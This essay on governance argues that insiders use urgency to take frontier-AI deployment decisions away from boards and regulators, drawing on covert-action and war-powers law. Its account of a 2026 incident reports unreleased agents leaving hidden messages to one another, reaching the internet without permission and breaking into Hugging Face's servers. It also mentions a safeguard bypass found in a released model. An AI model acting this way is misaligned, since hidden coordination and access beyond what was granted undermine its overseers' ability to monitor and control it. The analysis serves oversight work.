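# Keeping boards, regulators and the public in control of urgent AI deployment decisions

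## How urgency takes a decision away from its overseers

Several times a year, each leading AI company decides whether to deploy a new system. *Deployment* can mean using the system inside the company, sharing it with selected partners, releasing it to the general public, or publishing its *weights*, the numbers that make up a trained model, so that anyone with suitable hardware can run it. The decisions with the most at stake concern *frontier models*, the most capable general-purpose systems of their time. The *insiders* are the people who control a decision and its timing, usually a company's managers, or a president and staff when a government is acting. The *overseers* are the board, regulator, legislature or electorate entitled to review or stop the decision.

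Overseers can lose their authority over a decision without anyone abolishing it. Insiders act first, or commit themselves to acting, and give urgency as the reason. By the time the overseers meet, they face a worse choice than the one they were supposed to make.

### From training to published weights

A frontier model can pass through five stages. Many models stop at the fourth, where the public reaches the model over the internet and the weights stay on the company's servers. In the United States in late 2026 the position was roughly this:

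| Stage | Who decides | Who may object | Reversibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training and testing | Research managers | The board, if it hears of a problem | High: the company can pause a run or delete the model |
| Internal use | Managers | The board | High for access, but the code and research the model has produced remain |
| Partner access | Senior managers | The board; officials, mostly by persuasion | High: the company can update or cut off a hosted model |
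| Public release | Chief executive and senior managers | The board; officials, by persuasion or by order | Partial: access can end in an evening, at a high cost to users |
| Published weights | Chief executive and senior managers | The same bodies, but only beforehand | None: copies survive any withdrawal |

A model can affect the outside world during training, before anyone releases it. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that unreleased models it was testing had escaped their isolated environment and broken into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI took a week to realize that its own models were responsible, according to Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign by advocacy groups that track the company's promises to state attorneys general. OpenAI then paused some of its frontier training for two weeks, and on August 28 it restarted the large run it had held back,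 according to its *Path to Astra* (2026).

The next stage is internal use, which outsiders see very little of. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) predicted that the most advanced systems would be used first inside the companies that build them, and found that governance of this stage "appears absent". Public release draws complaints and scrutiny, to which companies often respond, but *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) points out that internal use generates no such signals. Companies have since added checks, which they run themselves. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for its GPT-6 Astra model describes a "blocking" alignment evaluation, which a model must pass before staff may use it. Anthropic introduced a 24-hour review before wider internal use of Claude Mythos Preview, a model with unusual hacking ability. But the Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic's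 Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* notes that the most worrying behavior emerged only later, in monitored use.

Partner access is the easiest kind of outside access to reverse. If only a few organizations use a hosted model, the developer can update or withdraw every copy with little disruption, which is why *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (2024) recommends starting there. Officials can also object at this stage. In spring 2026 the White House told Anthropic that it opposed extending Mythos to about 70 more companies, according to The Next Web's *White House opposes Anthropic's plan to expand Mythos access to 70 companies*. But the stage can be short. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reported that Anthropic went from judging that no existing safeguards were good enough for general use to releasing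 a public version in under three months.

Publishing a model's weights cannot be undone. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) explains that copies stay available permanently, users can remove the safeguards, and the developer can no longer monitor for misuse as it can with a hosted model. Developers also do not always choose when the weights come out. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023) records that in 2022 Stability AI planned to offer its image generator Stable Diffusion as a hosted service before releasing the weights, but someone leaked them 12 days in.

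The power to object is less clear than a table can show. At OpenAI, a committee of the nonprofit's board can halt a release, but its members are part-time. An executive order of June 2, 2026 invited developers to give the government up to 30 days' access to a model before release. WilmerHale's *New Executive Order Addressing Early Government Access to Frontier AI Models* (2026) stressed that the order created no government veto over launches. Ten days after the order, the government still used export controls to force a frontier model off the market.

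### How a fait accompli works

A *fait accompli* is an action that insiders complete before overseers can respond, and that is harder to reverse than it would have been to prevent. The idea is best known from territorial disputes. The political scientist Dan Altman counted 112 seizures of land by fait accompli between 1918 and 2016, against 13 public threats that got the other side to hand land over, according to The National Interest's *Wanna Conquer Some Territory?*. These figures count only successes, so they don't show how likely a single attempt was to work. The Dickey Center's *Dan Altman* (2026) summarizes his later book, which adds that states now tend to seize small regions and then try to avoid a war, in the hope that the loser will find the territory too small to fight over.

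In an AI company the same thing can happen without anyone planning it.

1. Insiders set the date and hold the evidence. Overseers know the test results that managers show them, and sometimes learn of a launch only when the public does, as the former OpenAI director Helen Toner has said of ChatGPT in 2022.
2. Commitments build up. Partners rebuild their products around the model, the sales team makes promises, and the chief executive tells the world that release is coming "soon". Each commitment is modest and most are sensible.
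3. The overseers meet late, with days or hours to absorb what the insiders have known for months.
4. Refusal now looks like the expensive option. Its costs fall at once on customers and partners whom everyone in the room can name, while the cost of going ahead is a risk that may never come to anything.

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a general-use version of Mythos, on Tuesday, June 9, 2026. On Thursday evening, Amazon told administration officials that its researchers had found a way around the safeguards. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) reports that on Friday officials spent hours trying and failing to persuade Anthropic to pull the model, gave the company 90 minutes in a call at 1 p.m., and sent a letter imposing export controls in the early evening. Users had lost access by about 10 p.m. The controls covered only foreign nationals, but Anthropic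 had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it cut off everyone, and access returned only on July 1, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026).

Later that June the White House asked OpenAI to limit its next model, GPT-5.6, to partners the government had approved. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) reports that this was the first time the US government had made such a request before a launch. Government testers examined the model, and OpenAI released it broadly on July 9, after a delay of about two weeks. Nobody lost a tool they already relied on. The comparison with the earlier case is imperfect, because OpenAI had just seen a competitor lose its best model, which added pressure to the government's polite request. Still, the two cases are about the closest the record comes to showing the same overseer acting before a release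 and after one.

A source close to Anthropic told Axios that the company had notified the government several times of Fable's planned release date and that the government had not objected. Overseers can act too late because they weren't paying attention, and the consequences are the same as when a company surprises them. A government can also rush a decision itself. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic complained that the government's letter gave no specifics of the security concern, which left the company to obey an urgent decision it could not examine.

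### When the urgency is real

Insiders who want to move fast tend to argue that a rival is about to release, that defenders need the tool, or that customers are waiting, and each of these claims can be true.

Rivals do react to one another within weeks. In April 2026 OpenAI announced GPT-5.5-Cyber, a security model that Business Today (2026) described as a response to Mythos. Rivalry is a sound argument for moving quickly when a competitor is certain to release the same capability soon, and holding back would therefore leave the public no safer. The argument is much weaker when only market share is at risk, and two companies can each cite the other indefinitely. OpenAI limited GPT-5.5-Cyber to approved users, so competition did not force a general release in that case.

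The argument from defense is the strongest of the three. A model that finds software flaws helps whoever uses it first, and every week of delay leaves open flaws that someone could have fixed. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic's AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* quotes a letter that technology leaders wrote after the Fable shutdown, saying the government had "taken the best models away from defenders" with no real risk to justify it. Anthropic's own tests later found that several weaker models could identify the same vulnerabilities as in the Amazon report. Anthropic has a stake in that result, and a source familiar with the government's thinking blamed the company for dismissing the report instead of fixing the problem or pausing access. But if the tests are right, the shutdown deprived defenders of more than two weeks of use and did very little for safety.

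Defenders' need for the model supports getting it to security teams quickly, which partner access already does. It supports general release only to the extent that the defenders who matter are too many or too little known for a partner list to reach. OpenAI took the narrower route in September 2026, when it opened Astra's advanced cybersecurity functions to a small group of testers first.

Customers are nearly always waiting, so the claim that they are waiting carries little information. TechRadar's *OpenAI warns about how good Astra model is at cracking cybersecurity* reported that the staggered release of Astra annoyed users enough that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, apologized. That annoyance is real but bearable. The harm is serious when people depend on a service and then lose it, which is a reason to review a model before release.

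Companies can also choose to wait. OpenAI delayed parts of Astra's development and release for several weeks that summer, even though there were customers, defenders and rivals to consider.

### The parts of a procedure

A procedure for urgent decisions has a few standard parts, which a simple example can show. Suppose the manager of an apartment building wants to cut down an old tree in the shared garden. Under the residents' rules, he must write to every household once he gets a contractor's quote. The quote is the *trigger*, the event that starts a duty to report or a time limit. Nobody may touch the tree during the *hold*, the next fourteen days, while the residents look into the matter. If a storm leaves the tree leaning over the playground, the manager may cut it down at once under a *waiver*, a power to skip or shorten the hold, usually because of an emergency. If the residents never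 reply, the *default* determines whether the tree comes down or stays up. Under a *sunset provision*, the manager's authority to order tree work ends on December 31 unless the residents vote to renew it.

A manager determined to fell the tree would look for requirements he could stretch. He might chat informally with the contractor instead of getting a quote, or interpret "leaning" loosely.

Governments were writing rules of this kind long before AI companies existed. The War Powers Resolution, which the US Congress passed in 1973, requires a president who sends forces into hostilities to report to Congress within 48 hours, and it limits fighting that Congress has not authorized to 60 days. Emergency powers allow an executive who has declared an emergency to act lawfully without waiting for the usual approval. Legislatures often attach sunset provisions to these powers so that they do not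 outlive the emergency.

These precedents are useful because they have faced determined opponents for decades, while AI procedures have only a few years of history, much of it from 2026. A president, like a chief executive, chooses when to act and has better information than the overseers. Legislators who object late must vote to abandon something already under way.

The analogy with war powers is weak in several places. Defense One's *Why the War Powers Resolution deadline doesn't actually constrain presidents* recounts how federal courts have long avoided deciding whether a president has broken the resolution. Companies have no constitutional powers to set against a statute, so the war powers record may understate what a law could do to them. But secrecy makes companies harder to constrain, because internal use of a model is much easier to hide than bombing. Software also spreads faster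 than armies. Fable was public for three days before the recall, and by then Anthropic described it as a model "deployed to hundreds of millions of people". A 60-day limit would have been no use. However, a model can also be withdrawn faster than an army, and Anthropic switched Fable off in an evening.

### What counts as a constraint

We can compare these different cases with a single test. A design constrained insiders if it stopped, delayed or altered an action, or penalized them for it. The government's request over GPT-5.6 passes because it delayed a release. The pressure on Anthropic also passes, because the company responded by training a new classifier (an automated filter on the model's requests and answers). The classifier blocks the technique in the Amazon report more than 99% of the time, but it also refuses more harmless requests. A fine that nobody has levied does not pass,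 though fear of it may lead insiders to delay an action.

Counting only a safety committee's formal requests for delay can miss most of the delays it causes. Zico Kolter, who chairs OpenAI's safety committee, testified in May 2026 that the committee had formally requested a delay twice. On many other occasions, he said, it had asked for more data before its final review, and the model came out later as a result. Not For Private Gain, which reports the testimony, notes that the public still doesn't know when or why any of this happened.

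Anticipated vetoes are even harder to count, because insiders who expect a refusal may never ask. "Companies will not screw with the White House," one person told Axios after the Fable recall, calling the result "a de-facto licensing regime". If that person is right, the recall's main effect will be that companies postpone or change launches without any official telling them to. An overseer can therefore have a record of zero vetoes either because insiders fear it or because they ignore it. Telling these cases apart requires evidence that a plan existed and then changed, such as a launch date that slipped, a memo, sworn testimony, or a difference in what the same company did when the overseer was weaker. Astra is hard to classify because OpenAI slowed it under the company's own rules, shortly after the Hugging Face break-in and about two months after the government had forced a competitor's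 model offline, and any of these could have been decisive.

Formal compliance makes a rule look stronger than it is. Presidents have usually filed the reports that the War Powers Resolution requires. Defense One compared Bill Clinton's 1999 letter on Kosovo with Barack Obama's 2011 letter on Libya and Donald Trump's 2026 letter on Iran, and found the wording almost identical. On a checklist, all three would count as compliant, and so would a company that sends officials a launch date, whether or not anyone reads the message. The Kosovo operation lasted 78 days and the Libyan one 222, and Congress never agreed to approve or disapprove either.

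## Telling overseers before the decision is made

Presidents sent Congress the letters on Kosovo, Libya and Iran after the bombing had already begun. To affect a decision, overseers have to hear sooner. A rule that requires insiders to tell them is called a *duty of notice*. Under the War Powers Resolution, presidents should also consult Congress beforehand "in every possible instance", but this leaves presidents to judge what is possible.

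A duty of notice has to specify who must be told, what they must be told, how far in advance, in what form, and what happens if they aren't told. An apartment manager who wants a tree cut down will use any gap in these rules. He could tell only the chair of the residents' association, in confidence, and not the households. He could announce "garden maintenance in March", which is true but doesn't tell residents that the tree is coming down. He could wait until the morning of the work to put a note under their doors, when it is too late for anyone to object. If the rules don't require a dated, signed letter, any later argument will be about what he said. He will probably send the notice if the treasurer refuses to pay any contractor without a copy of it, but if residents can only complain, he may decide to put up with the complaints.

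The United States has spent half a century working out these details for *covert action*, operations abroad in which the government hides its role. Covert action is more like an unreleased AI model than a war is in one respect, because overseers can't see it and depend on what insiders tell them. Congress required notice of covert action in 1974 and rewrote the requirement in 1980 and 1991.

### Three laws on covert action

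| | 1974 | 1980 | 1991 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who hears | Six committees, later eight | Two intelligence committees, or eight leaders in extraordinary circumstances | As in 1980 |
| What they hear | "Description and scope" of the operation | Any significant operation that officials expect to carry out | The president's written decision, naming the agencies involved |
| When | "In a timely fashion" | Normally beforehand, otherwise "in a timely fashion" | As in 1980 |
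| Written form | None | None | Required, within 48 hours if the president first decides orally |
| If insiders don't comply | No money for the operation | No money without a presidential decision; reasons for late notice | As in 1980, and no approval after the fact |

Before 1974, the CIA informally told a few senior members of Congress about some of its operations. Presidents preferred to sign nothing so that they could deny having known. Congress ended that arrangement with the Hughes-Ryan Amendment in December 1974, after press reports about CIA operations against Chile's elected government. The CIA could no longer spend money on an operation abroad, other than ordinary intelligence gathering, until the president had found it important to national security. That decision became known as a *finding*.

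The amendment faced a serious test within a year. The Ford administration briefed the committees on a secret program to arm factions in Angola's civil war. Some members objected, the story leaked, and in December 1975 the Senate voted to cut off the money. The cutoff became law early in 1976. Notice had allowed Congress to act, but the CIA concluded that too many people knew its secrets. By 1977 the agency had to report to eight committees, with well over a hundred members in total.

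President Carter's administration kept several operations from Congress during the Iran hostage crisis, including the one that smuggled six American diplomats out of Tehran with Canada's help in January 1980. A leak could have gotten the diplomats killed. Later that year, in the Intelligence Oversight Act, Congress agreed that far fewer of its members would be told about intelligence operations. In return, it required officials to report significant operations to the intelligence committees beforehand, though it did not give the committees a veto.

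Officials soon took advantage of the latitude the new terms left them. In 1984 William Casey, the director of the CIA, mentioned the mining of Nicaragua's harbors to the Senate committee in a single sentence of a long briefing. The chairman, Barry Goldwater, who supported the administration, missed it. When he learned of the CIA's role, he wrote Casey a furious letter. Casey apologized and signed an agreement about what future notifications would contain.

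The Iran-Contra affair exposed a worse gap. In November 1985 the CIA helped move American-made missiles from Israel to Iran, which the administration hoped would get hostages in Lebanon released. The president had not signed a finding to authorize the CIA's role. The agency's deputy director, John McMahon, insisted on one when he learned of the shipment, and on December 5 President Reagan signed a finding that retroactively approved everything officials had done and directed the CIA not to inform Congress. Another finding, in January 1986, covered further sales and also kept Congress out. Congress learned of the sales in November 1986, after a Lebanese magazine broke the story, and the national security adviser, John Poindexter, then tore up the December finding. The following month, the Justice Department argued that the word "timely" in the reporting requirement left the president almost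 complete discretion over when to report, a reading that would have made ten months of silence lawful.

Approval after the fact is a very weak check. Reagan could have considered whether sending the missiles was a good idea before they were shipped. After the shipment, he was deciding whether to leave CIA officers exposed for something they had already done, and nearly any president would choose to protect them.

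In 1991 Congress barred findings from authorizing anything that has already happened. If there is no time to write a finding, the president can decide orally, but someone must record the decision at the time, and a written finding must follow within 48 hours. This is a sensible concession to urgency, because it delays the paperwork by up to two days but still requires approval before the action.

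No retroactive finding has come to light since 1991, although secrecy makes that weaker evidence than it would be in other fields. If the rule works, it is most likely because it gives subordinates a specific document to ask for. McMahon demanded a finding even under the looser law, because his people would have to answer for an unauthorized operation. After 1991, any CIA lawyer could ask for a dated signature and refuse to release money without it.

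There is also some evidence that officials drop plans because they have to tell Congress about them. The press reported in 1983 that the Reagan administration had dropped a scheme to overthrow Suriname's military ruler after the intelligence committees objected. Robert Gates, a former CIA director, wrote in his memoir *From the Shadows* (1996) that some crazy schemes might have been approved if the officials in the room hadn't expected hard questions from Congress. Gates spent his career on the side that had to answer those questions, so he had little reason to flatter Congress.

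The law is still weak on timing because Congress kept the word "timely" in its 1991 rewrite. In 1989, President George H. W. Bush had told the Senate committee that when he couldn't give notice beforehand, he expected to give it within a few days, but he reserved a constitutional right to wait longer.

### Telling only eight people

In extraordinary circumstances a president may still tell only eight members of Congress: the two party leaders in each house, and the senior member from each party on the two intelligence committees. They usually can't bring staff, keep notes or discuss what they hear with colleagues. After a briefing in July 2003 on the National Security Agency's secret surveillance program, Senator Jay Rockefeller wrote to Vice President Dick Cheney by hand that he felt unable to evaluate the program fully, let alone endorse it, because he could consult neither staff nor a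 lawyer. He kept a sealed copy, and the program carried on. (Lawyers disagree about whether it counted as covert action, but the administration restricted its briefings in much the same way.)

The CIA told even fewer people about its interrogation program. According to the Senate Intelligence Committee's 2014 report, the committee's two leaders first heard of the harsh techniques in September 2002, after the agency had begun using them. The full committee wasn't told until September 2006, hours before President George W. Bush publicly announced the program. Nancy Pelosi, who attended a 2002 briefing as a leader of the House committee, said in 2009 that officials hadn't told her waterboarding was in use. The CIA's records described a briefing on techniques already in use, but nobody could produce a record of the meeting that both sides accepted.

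Eight congressional leaders have real power, and any of them can telephone the president. But it is hard for people to object when they have been told a secret and can't check it with anyone, and insiders can answer later complaints by pointing out that Congress knew. Telling so few people may protect insiders more than it restrains them. In 2010 Congress required presidents to give written reasons for limiting notice to these leaders, to reconsider the limit after 180 days, and to give the rest of the committee a general description of the finding.

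A company that tells only its board chair about an unreleased model creates the same difficulty. The company could reduce it with little effort by letting the chair consult a lawyer and a technical adviser who accept the same duty of secrecy.

### What OpenAI's directors heard in 2022 and 2023

OpenAI's nonprofit board could fire the chief executive, while no congressional committee has a comparable power over a covert action. But no written duty to notify the board has become public. Most of the sworn evidence about what the directors heard comes from *Musk v. Altman*, which went to trial in spring 2026. In that case, Elon Musk, who owns a competitor, accused OpenAI of abandoning its charitable mission. Natasha McCauley, a director from 2018 to 2023, testified that the nonprofit structure relied on the company's leaders to keep the board informed. Piedmont Exedra reported her saying that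 by the end, the directors "had real doubts that we could trust what the CEO was telling us".

Toner testified that the directors learned of ChatGPT's November 2022 launch through social media and that she was used to the board not being informed, according to Daily Journal's *OpenAI board learned of ChatGPT launch on social media, former director testifies*. OpenAI had called ChatGPT a "research preview", and outside developers could already use models from the same family, so managers may not have seen the launch as a decision for the board. A rule requiring managers to tell the board before opening any new product to the public would have covered the launch, whether or not anyone predicted its success.

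In a separate episode that winter, Microsoft tested an early version of OpenAI's unreleased GPT-4 in its Bing search engine in India before the two companies' joint Deployment Safety Board had reviewed it. Microsoft first denied this, then confirmed it to The New York Times in 2024 and said that the board had given its approval later. Congress has forbidden this kind of after-the-fact approval for covert action since 1991. According to Keach Hagey's biography of Altman, *The Optimist* (2025), OpenAI's independent directors found out about the test when an employee stopped one of them in a hallway after a six-hour board meeting at which nobody had mentioned it.

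The 2023 dispute over GPT-4 Turbo is about whether Altman misreported legal advice. Mira Murati, then the chief technology officer, testified that Altman told her the legal team had cleared a new model to skip the internal safety board. *Under Threat of Perjury, OpenAI's Former CTO Is Admitting Some Very Interesting Stuff* (Dupré, 2026) reports that she said no when asked whether he was telling the truth. Musk's lawyer went further and contended that Altman had released GPT-4 Turbo without a safety review. Murati's answer doesn't establish that, because Altman could have misreported the legal advice even if a review took place. She also told the court that Altman would say "one thing to one person and completely the opposite to another person", according to *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos,' distrust* (Khaleej Times, 2026).

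David Schizer, an expert on nonprofits whom Musk's side paid to testify, said that if the lawyer's version was true, a board could not accept such conduct even if the model turned out to be safe. The principle is sound whatever happened with GPT-4 Turbo, because a board that forgives every skipped review that ends well encourages managers to risk skipping them.

Altman testified that he "was not trying to deceive the Board" and regretted what he called misunderstandings, according to KTVU's *Live updates*. He acknowledged that trust between him and the directors had broken down. Zico Kolter testified that in his experience OpenAI had not put profit ahead of safety, but he joined the board in August 2024, after the earlier episodes. On May 18 the jury found that Musk had sued too late. The judge adopted the verdict and dismissed the claims, so no court has decided whether Altman misled the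 board.

Toner and McCauley both voted to fire Altman, so they have an interest in showing that they were right. But the evidence for the India test doesn't depend on their word, and the argument over GPT-4 Turbo depended on a conversation because there was apparently no document to consult. If OpenAI had required a signed, dated record of each model's review before release, the directors could have checked it.

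### Who knew what before the Hugging Face break-in

In those disputes, the directors complained that the chief executive kept things from them. When OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, the information seems to have stopped much lower in the company. The timeline below combines OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) with the critics' account by Not For Private Gain, which supplies the June 27 and July 7 dates. In the timeline, *agents* are copies of OpenAI's models that were carrying out tasks in training and testing.

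| Date in 2026 | What happened | Who knew |
|---|---|---|
| May 12 | Agents that should have been working separately begin leaving one another messages | Apparently nobody at OpenAI |
| Late May | A team sees an agent using the messages, and cases of forbidden internet access | That team |
| June 27 | Responders link suspicious activity to a cybersecurity evaluation, and advise that stopping it "was not required" | The responders |
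| July 4–5 | The agents' activity knocks out an internal service, and OpenAI opens a security incident | The leaders of the response, who don't know about the messages |
| July 7 | Cybersecurity evaluations resume | As on July 5 |
| July 16 | Hugging Face announces that an AI agent has attacked it | The public, but not whose agent it was |
| July 19–20 | A security alert leads OpenAI to the agents, and then to the link with Hugging Face | OpenAI's investigators |
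| July 21 | OpenAI tells Hugging Face and the public | Everyone |

The decision to restart the evaluations on July 7 probably mattered most. The leaders handling the outage had fixed the faults they knew about, but OpenAI acknowledges that they did not know the message board existed or why it mattered. A team elsewhere in the company had seen both the messages and the internet access about six weeks earlier. If the leaders had known what that team saw, they would have had a good reason to keep the evaluations switched off. The attack on Hugging Face began within days of the restart.

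Not For Private Gain concludes from the June 27 advice and the restart that the break-in was foreseeable and avoidable. That is easier to say in hindsight than it would have been in June, when the responders were looking at odd activity in a test designed to make models hack things. The criticism is stronger for July, after the agents had crashed a server.

OpenAI took either ten days or about one day to tell Hugging Face, depending on when the count starts. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face* counts from the attack on July 11. By OpenAI's own dates, the company told Hugging Face about a day after connecting its models to the attack. Both counts are right, but the choice of starting point matters for a deadline. The incident-reporting deadlines in California and EU law also run from when a company learns of an incident, so a company that notices late can still comply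 fully. Meanwhile, Hugging Face had gone to the police and then, as The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* describes, spent five days after its announcement without knowing who was responsible.

The public learned what had happened in stages. In its statement of July 21, OpenAI (2026) described an escape during an evaluation and wrote that its security team had discovered the activity internally. That was true of the alert on July 19, but the alert came three days after Hugging Face had announced the attack, and the statement left out the warning signs in May. By July 24, other AI executives were demanding more detail (Forlini, 2026). OpenAI researchers disclosed the May 12 date in early August, and the company published its full technical report on August 26.

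It isn't clear how much OpenAI's own overseers knew. On July 21 OpenAI said it was regularly briefing the Safety and Security Committee, which Kolter chairs, on its new controls, but nobody outside the company has established whether the committee heard anything in May, June or early July. By coincidence, Kolter was in court testifying about OpenAI's safeguards on May 12, the day the agents left their first message.

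### Reporting events instead of judging their importance

Even if OpenAI had been strictly required to notify the committee, in writing and in advance, of any significant safety problem, the team that saw the messages in May would probably not have reported them, because it didn't realize they were significant. A duty to notify the board fails when staff don't recognize that what they see is something the board should hear about. The covert action laws have the same flaw, since officials decide which operations are "significant" enough to report.

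A better trigger is an event that a tired engineer can recognize without understanding it. One such event happened in May, when a model reached the internet without having been given access. Another is restarting a test that was stopped after a security incident. The engineer would file a short report, and someone whose job is to compare reports from different teams would decide what to send to the board. Neither the May team nor the July leaders needed to work out the whole story, because someone only had to compare what each group knew.

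The obvious drawback is the number of reports. Not For Private Gain notes that one OpenAI employee admitted that "related incidents have been happening for a while", and directors who receive forty such reports a month will stop reading them. A running count of incidents may serve them better. When OpenAI reviewed its records, it found that unauthorized communication between agents had risen during a training run that contributed to the model chiefly responsible. A director with no engineering background could ask why such a count was rising. But someone has to keep the count, and OpenAI has acknowledged that the automated monitors that read its models' written reasoning were not running on the evaluations in question.

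Staff also have to feel safe filing the report. In October 2026, OpenAI defended dismissing several AI safety researchers over an alleged breach of trust, and the researchers warned that their colleagues would now be afraid to raise concerns, according to CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"*. A compulsory report is easier to file than a voluntary one, because an engineer who must log every case of forbidden internet access is following an instruction and doesn't have to accuse anyone.

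## Starting a time limit that insiders cannot define away

A report can start a time limit, after which the action has to stop unless the overseers approve it. But insiders then have a reason to word the report so that the time limit never starts. American presidents have had that reason since November 1973, when Congress passed the War Powers Resolution over Richard Nixon's veto. Their record is the longest available on how well such a time limit works when the people who write the reports want to avoid it.

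### The law, section by section

Section 3 of the U.S. Congress's *War Powers Resolution* (1973) requires the president to consult Congress before sending troops into hostilities. According to the Congressional Research Service's history, *The War Powers Resolution*, the House committee behind the bill wanted presidents to ask members for advice while the decision was still open, and rejected the idea that informing them was enough. Presidents have often only informed Congress, as in 1975, when Gerald Ford ordered his staff to notify congressional leaders before operations began and his administration counted that as consultation.

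Section 4 requires a written report within 48 hours when troops enter hostilities or a situation where hostilities are clearly imminent. It also requires one when troops equipped for combat enter another country or substantially enlarge a combat force already there. Only actual or imminent hostilities, which section 4(a)(1) covers, start the time limit.

Under section 5(b), the president then has 60 days to end the operation, unless Congress declares war, authorizes the fighting, extends the period by law, or cannot meet because of an attack on the United States. The president can take up to 30 more days by certifying in writing that the troops need the time to withdraw safely. Anderson (2026) points out in *Law and the Iran War, After the First 60 Days* that the limit can fall on the 62nd day, because the report can come two days into the fighting. Section 5(c) lets Congress order the troops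 out sooner by *concurrent resolution*, a measure that both houses pass and the president cannot veto, although a 1983 Supreme Court decision put that power in doubt.

Congress also bound itself to a timetable, so that a committee chair could not bury a bill to authorize the fighting.

| Days left of the 60 | What has to happen |
|---|---|
| 30 | Last day to introduce a bill with guaranteed votes |
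| 24 | The first chamber's committee sends the bill to the floor, and the chamber votes within three days |
| 14 | The other chamber's committee does the same, with a vote within three days |
| 4 | Negotiators from the two chambers file their report on any differences |
| 0 | Both chambers act on that report |

Either chamber can vote to depart from these dates. The law provides that it gives presidents no new authority, though people sometimes read it as permission for any war shorter than 60 days. The Congressional Research Service's *Understanding the War Powers Resolution* (2025) describes the period mainly as time for Congress to approve unauthorized fighting.

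If Congress does nothing, the operation must end. Administrations of both parties have objected to this default more than to anything else in the law. They argue that with a fixed date, the enemy knows how long to hold out, troops face greater risk, and Congress can end a war without anyone having to vote against it. The first two objections are strong in a war. The third is weaker because a president can ask for a vote, and section 6 guarantees one.

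### A limit that was supposed to start by itself

The drafters expected some presidents to file no report, so Section 5(b) counts the 60 days from the date when a report "is submitted or is required to be submitted", whichever comes first. A president gains no time by withholding the report, because the facts determine when it is due. The House committee also defined "hostilities" broadly to include a confrontation where nobody had fired but there was a clear danger of fighting.

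The broad definition appeared in the committee's report but not in the law, which also named nobody to decide whether a report was "required". From 1975 to March 2017, presidents submitted 168 reports, and only one cited section 4(a)(1). Ford filed it in May 1975 after sending forces to retake the *Mayaguez*, an American merchant ship that Cambodia had seized. The operation was over by the time he reported it, so no president's report in that period openly started the limit on an operation that was still going.

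Members of Congress asked the courts to decide instead. In 1981 a group that grew to 29 members sued over American military advisers in El Salvador, and 29 other members joined the case to oppose them. The judge left the question to Congress. When 111 House members sued over naval operations in the Persian Gulf in 1987, another court said their dispute was "primarily with fellow legislators".

Congress once set the start date of the limit itself. Ronald Reagan sent Marines to Lebanon in 1982 as part of an international peacekeeping force, and reported to Congress three times without citing section 4(a)(1), the last time after two Marines had died in fighting. On September 29, 1983, Congress passed a law declaring that the 60-day limit had started on August 29. Reagan signed it, but only because it also authorized the Marines to stay for another 18 months, replacing the 60-day limit with one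 about nine times as long. A truck bomb killed 241 American service members in Beirut on October 23. In February 1984, more than a year before the authorization ran out, Reagan announced that the Marines would leave their positions.

### How presidents kept it from starting

The simplest way to avoid the time limit is to be vague about whether it has started. Presidents usually describe their reports as "consistent with" the War Powers Resolution and don't name a subsection. If anyone later claims that the 60 days have expired, the administration can answer that it was reporting the arrival of combat-equipped troops, which doesn't start the 60-day limit. This has little downside for the administration, since Congress still gets its letter.

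The Reagan administration made a more ambitious argument in a second dispute. In May 1987 an Iraqi missile killed 37 sailors on the USS *Stark* in the Persian Gulf. The navy then began escorting Kuwaiti oil tankers, some of the ships struck mines, and an American fighter fired on an Iranian aircraft. The administration argued that these incidents were isolated and did not amount to hostilities. In August it announced "imminent danger" pay for military personnel in the Gulf, while denying that hostilities there were imminent.

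Later administrations turned this into a general theory of *intermittent hostilities*, in which the limit stops when the shooting stops and the next exchange of fire starts a fresh 60 days. Anderson describes how Joe Biden's administration used it to justify several rounds of air strikes on Iran-backed militias in Iraq and Syria over a period of years, a practice the lawyer Brian Finucane has called "salami slicing". The Trump administration relied on a version of it in the 2026 war with Iran. The theory is reasonable for unconnected incidents, but much less so when the same forces are fighting the same opponent for the same reasons as before.

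The bombing of Libya began on March 19, 2011, and American aircraft were still taking part in the NATO campaign when the 60-day limit expired in May. In June, Harold Koh, the State Department's legal adviser, told a Senate committee that the operation did not count as hostilities because the mission, the danger to American forces, the risk of escalation and the military means used were all limited. He did not consider the danger to Libyans, so on his reading a president with better drones can fight for longer without asking Congress. The New York Times reported that the senior lawyers at the Pentagon and in the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel had advised Barack Obama that the limit did apply. Obama chose Koh's view over theirs, so the president decided the meaning of a law that was supposed to limit him.

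The self-defense argument has a longer history. Administrations have suggested that forces who return fire while on a lawful mission have not been "introduced" into hostilities, because the other side started the fighting. Reagan's lawyers argued along these lines about the tanker escorts, and Biden's about the campaign against the Houthis, the Yemeni movement that began attacking ships in the Red Sea in late 2023. Sailors have to be able to shoot down a missile without waiting for a vote. But the president chooses where to send the ships, and an escort mission through waters under attack will probably have to defend itself every few days. By January 2024 American forces were also bombing launch sites inside Yemen.

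In May 1999, during the bombing of Yugoslavia over Kosovo, Congress passed an emergency spending law that helped pay for the operation. The Clinton Justice Department argued that by funding the war, Congress had authorized it. Section 8(a)(1) of the War Powers Resolution was written to block this inference. Under it, a spending law counts as authorization only if it specifically authorizes the fighting and states that it does so for the purposes of the resolution. The department replied that the Congress of 1973 could not dictate how a later Congress expresses its approval. That is a respectable constitutional argument, but it fits poorly with what Congress wanted, since the House had split 213 to 213 on endorsing the air campaign a few weeks before the spending law passed. The department published its reasoning in December 2000, a year and a half after the bombing ended.

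### Whether wars got shorter anyway

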